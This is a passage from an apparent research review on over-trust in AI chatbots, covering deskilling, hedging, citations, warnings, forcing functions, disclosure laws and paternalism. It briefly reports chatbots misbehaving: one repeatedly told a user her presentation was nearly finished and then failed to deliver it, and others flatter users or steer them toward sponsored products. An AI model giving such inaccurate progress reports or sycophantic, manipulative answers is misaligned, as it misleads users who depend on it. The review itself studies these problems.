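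A newer trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The less experienced doctors' combined rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mainly because the three with the lowest starting rates did few of the colonoscopies in the last phase.

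The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%. Those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Both studies involved a tool that helps doctors spot things on a screen. A chatbot can also take over the reasoning, though it can explain that reasoning too.

### Feeling more competent than one is

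People who have become less able may not know it. In March 2026, Koch proposed the term *metacognitive decoupling* for a gap that opens when AI improves people's work more than their understanding, and they judge themselves by the work. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. If a student scores 60 alone and 85 with a chatbot, but expects to score 80 alone, the chatbot has improved her work by 25 points and she overestimates her own ability by 20.

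Koch relies mainly on work by Fernandes and others, in which people used AI to solve law school admission problems and overestimated their scores. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. With AI this pattern weakened or disappeared, which Koch attributes to weak and strong performers producing similar-looking work. But participants were judging how well they had done with AI, so the result doesn't show how well they thought they could do without it. Koch's paper is a synthesis and adds no new data.

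Contractor and Reyes asked students directly, after the final test, how much AI had changed their scores. The estimates of those who had been allowed to use it came close to the measured effect. Having just taken two tests without AI probably helped them. Koch also expects the gap to be smaller when people get independent evidence of what they can do. Someone who always has a chatbot open gets little such evidence.

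Overconfident people sometimes rely on AI too little rather than too much. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

### Users who say they can do more

Many regular users feel that AI has made them more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users, through video diaries and interviews of about two hours. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. This is broader than epistemic agency, but some of the gains were epistemic. Koh, the parent of an autistic child, had not known what to ask the specialists but reported now being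 able to test whether they were "worth their expertise", which would mean the chatbot had helped Koh choose which specialists to depend on.

Errors rarely deter these users. A chatbot repeatedly told Rhonda, a business owner, that her investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she also credited with helping her leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, laughed off an invented figure in some investment advice because he had never trusted the chatbot that gave it. Both relied on a source they knew to be unreliable because they thought the benefits outweighed the mistakes.

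People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains and used chatbots for the most sensitive matters. They may benefit most because they have few people to ask, which also means they may have nobody to point out a bad answer.

Google funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. The study was unlikely to include people who had tried chatbots and given up on them. Self-reports are no better evidence of gains than of losses, and Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people less able later. Some participants feared this themselves. Travis thought, "You're getting dumb," when he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum.

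Even so, an ability that depends on a tool is still an ability. Koh can ask specialists better questions today, whether or not Koh could have prepared them alone. The dependence matters if the tool becomes unavailable, or if it gets worse and Koh can't tell.

### Which uses build judgment?

People seem to learn most when they do the part of the work that exercises the skill. The best evidence comes from experiments that steered a random subset of an AI tool's users towards learning from it, since keener students may otherwise choose better ways to use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written guidance reduced how often students pasted questions into the tool but did not improve their exam results.

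These gains are relative to people who used the same tool without steering, so some of the gains may only undo harm from using the tool. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that encouraged people to think about how they were using AI reduced their requests for answers. When they later worked without AI, they scored close to, but no higher than, people who had never had it.

Having people do a task while AI assesses and guides them looks more promising than having AI do it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy this way. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

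If the woman with back pain asks only whether she can take ibuprofen, she learns about one drug. If she also asks why and checks the reason with her pharmacist, she may learn that related painkillers such as naproxen are also dangerous with warfarin. She would then know enough, even without a pharmacist's training, to be suspicious if a chatbot told her that naproxen is fine.

### When people can no longer check

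A person who loses that kind of knowledge will believe more wrong answers and be less likely to discover that the chatbot is unreliable. Suppose one user catches half of a chatbot's errors and another, who is out of practice, catches a tenth. The table shows what happens over 100 answers if an update makes the chatbot worse.

| Chatbot's error rate | Catches half of errors | Catches a tenth of errors |
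|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 caught, 2 believed | 0.4 caught, 3.6 believed |
| 20% | 10 caught, 10 believed | 2 caught, 18 believed |

The first user sees the errors rise from two to ten, which is a good reason to trust the chatbot less. The second sees only two, as many as the first saw when the chatbot was working well, and may keep trusting it. People who check less can still end up with fewer false beliefs if the chatbot improves, but only while it stays good.

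There is some evidence that AI can weaken the skills people need to check its work. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance were worse at understanding code and finding faults in it, which are the skills needed to check a program written by AI. The effect was strongest among those who used AI passively.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and others that tested people before, during and after conversations with AI. The conversations improved participants' accuracy at the time, but participants were no more accurate at the start of later sessions. Their accuracy on new items right after using AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI over the same period, so it can't show that AI caused the fall.

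## What reduces over-trust without making people reject good answers?

The most promising remedies help people see which answers to doubt, such as hedges on uncertain answers, sources that users can check, and feedback on whether they were right. General warnings have done little in most trials, and designs that make people slow down often lead them to reject good advice along with bad. No remedy has eliminated over-reliance, and several that reduce it make a chatbot less pleasant to use.

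### What a remedy has to achieve

A remedy for over-trust should reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. A warning that reduced both equally would only make people reject more right answers in exchange for accepting fewer wrong ones.

Even a remedy that meets this standard can do harm, because most chatbots give far more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is wrong with probability *p*. A remedy lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *w* percentage points and acceptance of right answers by *r* points. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the remedy helps only when

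p × w > (1 − p) × r

Take a remedy with *w* = 15 and *r* = 5, which looks like a clear success.

| Chatbot's error rate | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 | Right answers lost, per 100 | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 fewer mistakes |
| 20% | 3 | 4 | 1 more mistake |
| 4% | 0.6 | 4.8 | About 4 more mistakes |

Many experiments use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, which can make a remedy look better than it would be in everyday use. On the other hand, a person who doubts a right answer may check it and then accept it, losing only time. One of the two mistakes can also do more harm than the other, as it does for the woman who takes warfarin. Still, the safest way to meet the condition is to keep *r* small by raising doubts only about the answers that deserve them.

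### Do general warnings work?

ChatGPT's standard warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested it in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026). They gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received advice attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

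The students in both groups rarely followed the advice, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious. The cases were also ambiguous, so the trial couldn't show whether a warning helps people tell right advice from wrong.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got hints from which they had to work out the recommended answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

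| What came with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Hints instead of an answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and only on the task without the jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so this one improvement could be due to chance. None of the additions significantly improved people's scores on either task.

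Warnings about particular weaknesses look more useful. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe a study by Cabrera and others in which people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading where the AI tended to fail. A warning that a chatbot often misses interactions between medicines would give the woman a reason to check this answer in particular.

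General suspicion can also lower accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones too and did worse overall. Half of that chatbot's answers were wrong, so suspicion would probably lower accuracy even more with a more reliable chatbot.

Companies may have commercial reasons to drop warnings. In James O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that removing medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so use the product more.

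### Wording that admits doubt

Unlike a general warning, a hedge can single out one answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no questions. Most participants could use an AI search engine, but half of its answers were wrong. For one group, some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

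| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without added hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically clear difference. Compared with people whose AI never hedged, people whose AI used these hedges did better on the questions the AI got wrong and no worse on those it got right. But they still scored slightly below people who had no AI.

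A comparison within the first-person group is less favourable to hedging. These people accepted 48% of wrong answers with a hedge and 56% without one. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 92%. By the formula above, hedges with these effects would reduce mistakes only if the chatbot were wrong more than about a quarter of the time, largely because the researchers hedged right answers as well as wrong ones. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong would do much better, and Steyvers and colleagues' work suggests that a model's internal probabilities could help it do this.

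*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's reliance on an answer also depended on its opening words. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". A developer could therefore choose phrases that produce roughly the level of reliance an answer deserves.

However, people like a hedging chatbot less. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Microsoft now includes such phrases in its design advice, but its *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

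There is a little evidence from everyday use. Of the 11 features Biswas and Lin analysed in conversations, only uncertain wording was associated with a small shift towards users asking for support rather than disputing the answer.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Sources can help people reject wrong answers and accept right ones, while explanations make them accept more of both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested 308 people on hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They added an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither to right and wrong answers. The last two columns below estimate how many final answers would be right at two error rates, assuming people accepted answers at the same rates as in the study.

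| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final score if AI is wrong 50% of the time | Final score if AI is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People do best with sources alone when the AI is wrong half the time, but with both sources and an explanation when it is more accurate. A designer who looked only at over-reliance would remove the explanations, and users of a more accurate chatbot would then get fewer right answers overall.

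When a link was available, people opened it only about a quarter of the time. People click on the sources in Google's AI summaries far less often than that, so links may help less in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues' links were also real and relevant, but Ding and colleagues found that people trust answers more even when the citations are random, so a chatbot with poor citations could make over-trust worse.

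Credible-looking sources can mislead experts too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then with an AI system that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

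When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they didn't. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they didn't. Relying on the citations was reasonable, since the AI was right far more often when they seemed to support its answer, but it gave physicians little protection when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Everyone saw citations, so the study can't show how the physicians would have done without them.

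Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice wrong answers. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. Three questions are too few to settle much, but software that highlighted contradictions would draw attention to answers worth checking.

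How well each of these cues works depends on how much effort it saves. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. That fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when the expected loss from not checking outweighs the effort. A link to the exact sentence about warfarin would help the woman more than a link to a 40-page document.

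### Making people think first

Psychologists call a design that interrupts automatic agreement a *cognitive forcing function*. It may make people wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or commit to their own answer first.

In an early experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, people had to find the main source of carbohydrate in a meal and replace it, with help from an AI whose suggestions were right 75% of the time. When the AI got the source wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they simply saw it with an explanation or confidence score, and 48% of the time if a forcing function slowed them down. But the forcing functions didn't improve people's choices across all the meals, so people may also have rejected some correct suggestions. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and they were already better at the task.

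Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several designs for checking AI-written plans and drafts. The Assumptions design led to less over-reliance than the WhatIf design, but no other pair differed clearly.

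Bo and colleagues' hints were a forcing function too. In the bean-jar task, they reduced how often people moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also how often people moved at all towards good advice, from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time spent on their first guess, people who got hints spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got the advice without hints.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six obstacles with 24 people on short writing tasks:

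- writing a prompt of at least 20 words
- drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's
- holding down four keys at once to read the reply
- reading the reply in 15-second glimpses
- getting one sentence at a time
- getting only questions in return

All six obstacles made the work slower and harder, but also made people feel that the result was more their own. They helped when the extra effort went into the writing and got in the way when it went into operating the interface. The reported measures did not include how many wrong answers people accepted, so the greater sense of ownership does not show that the obstacles reduce over-trust.

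### Rewards, feedback and lessons

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who were paid for accuracy and told whether they were right followed far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, which is one of the best results so far. Money alone seems weaker, as it did little to restore "I don't know" answers in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Feedback is hard to provide outside a laboratory because a chatbot company usually doesn't know how its advice turned out.

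Lessons can be given to anyone in advance, but few researchers have tested whether they help people reject wrong answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students who had attended a workshop had about half the odds of accepting a ready-made prompt. They were especially likely to reject vague prompts, and if they did use one, they asked more follow-up questions. The effect on judging answers is less clear. Students judged answers to precise prompts more accurately than answers to vague ones, and this difference was larger after the workshop. That could mean they had become better at judging answers to precise prompts or worse at judging answers to vague ones.

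Training doesn't fully protect experts from over-trust. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those given suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so they might have done even worse without it.

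*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, by Ayre, Taba and colleagues, tested an animation and a set of images with 592 Australians who had no university education. The main outcome was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions, which matters for safety but doesn't measure how they judge the answers.

Understanding the technology may not make it seem less human either. In *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022) taught children and parents to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards, participants saw such assistants as slightly more like a friend. The study was small and had no comparison group, but courses designed to reduce over-trust should be tested for this effect.

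### Would a less human-like chatbot help?

In Tech Policy Press, Michal Luria argues that chatbots should be less human-like by default. She writes that a chatbot can support someone emotionally without claiming to have had the same feelings, and that robot designers already make machines that deliberately don't look human.

There is little evidence that making conversational AI less human-like or its wording plainer would reduce over-trust. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, human-like features did not change trust overall, though the results varied by country. In *The Decision to Verify*, warm wording seemed to make people agree more in general, so plainer wording would probably make them accept fewer right answers too.

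Removing every human-like cue could do harm, because the first-person "I'm not sure" reduced over-reliance more than the impersonal "It's unclear" without making the system seem more human. It is better to remove language that implies something false, such as a claim to have double-checked an answer or to have shared the user's experience. The case for avoiding excessive warmth is stronger, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them wrong more often. A plainer model might therefore give users fewer mistakes to catch.

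### What can disclosure correct?

A notice that a chatbot is AI corrects the belief that it is a person. This protects people in cases like the website help chat, where Smith mistook the chatbot for a person and spared its feelings. It does much less for people who open ChatGPT on purpose because, as Luria points out, most of them already know it is AI.

Freire and colleagues suspect that knowing a chatbot is an AI may not be enough to prevent over-trust. A user can read a notice saying so and still believe that the chatbot checked a source or would have warned her of any danger. The notice also doesn't make the answer less fluent or one-sided. Voters changed their minds after talking to chatbots they knew to be AI, and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly stop shoppers from choosing the books a chatbot was promoting.

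Lawmakers nevertheless rely heavily on disclosure. Blanchard and colleagues note that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. The Act exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious, and it set this duty to start in August 2026.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services, which included a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

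These duties address what people believe about a chatbot or how long they talk to it, but they don't require a company to show that its users can tell right answers from wrong ones. Liability may give companies a stronger reason to care whether users can do this. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

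### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write similar aims into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the aim of "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, covers honesty and human agency.

Outsiders can measure some of this behaviour. Researchers already test many companies' models for sycophancy, and can count how often a chatbot hedges or gives its sources. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the checkable answers in their collection appealed to research, experts or other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links. They also date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't show whether models follow the newer documents.

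It is harder to measure whether users think more independently. A model could, in every reply, encourage people to reach their own conclusions and still have no effect on what they do. To find out, a developer would have to plant errors in a test version, as the experiments above did, and publish how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

### Is it paternalistic to protect people from their own trust?

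Adults are entitled to decide whom to believe, and many have good reasons to accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg loses little if the answer is wrong. A company that makes her wait, guess first or hold down four keys takes up her time to prevent a mistake she was willing to risk. These measures may also be hardest on people who want a clear answer and have nobody else to ask.

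This objection is strong against forced delays but weak against honest hedges and good sources. A hedge leaves the decision to the user and gives her information about the chance of error, which she needs in order to decide whether to check the answer and usually can't work out herself. Removing the hedge would also influence her judgment, because the developer would then be presenting a doubtful answer as a sure one.

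A defender of friction could reply that people sometimes want to be held back. A student preparing for an exam may choose a tutor that refuses to give answers, much as people set limits on their own screen time. Such a design respects her choice as long as she can turn the restriction off. Children are a harder case because adults already make many such choices for them.

Anthropic's constitution suggests a useful standard for reliance on a chatbot, which is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The woman with back pain would probably be glad if the chatbot asked about her other medicines before it answered. She would have less reason to be glad if it made her guess first, since she knows nothing about how the two drugs interact.
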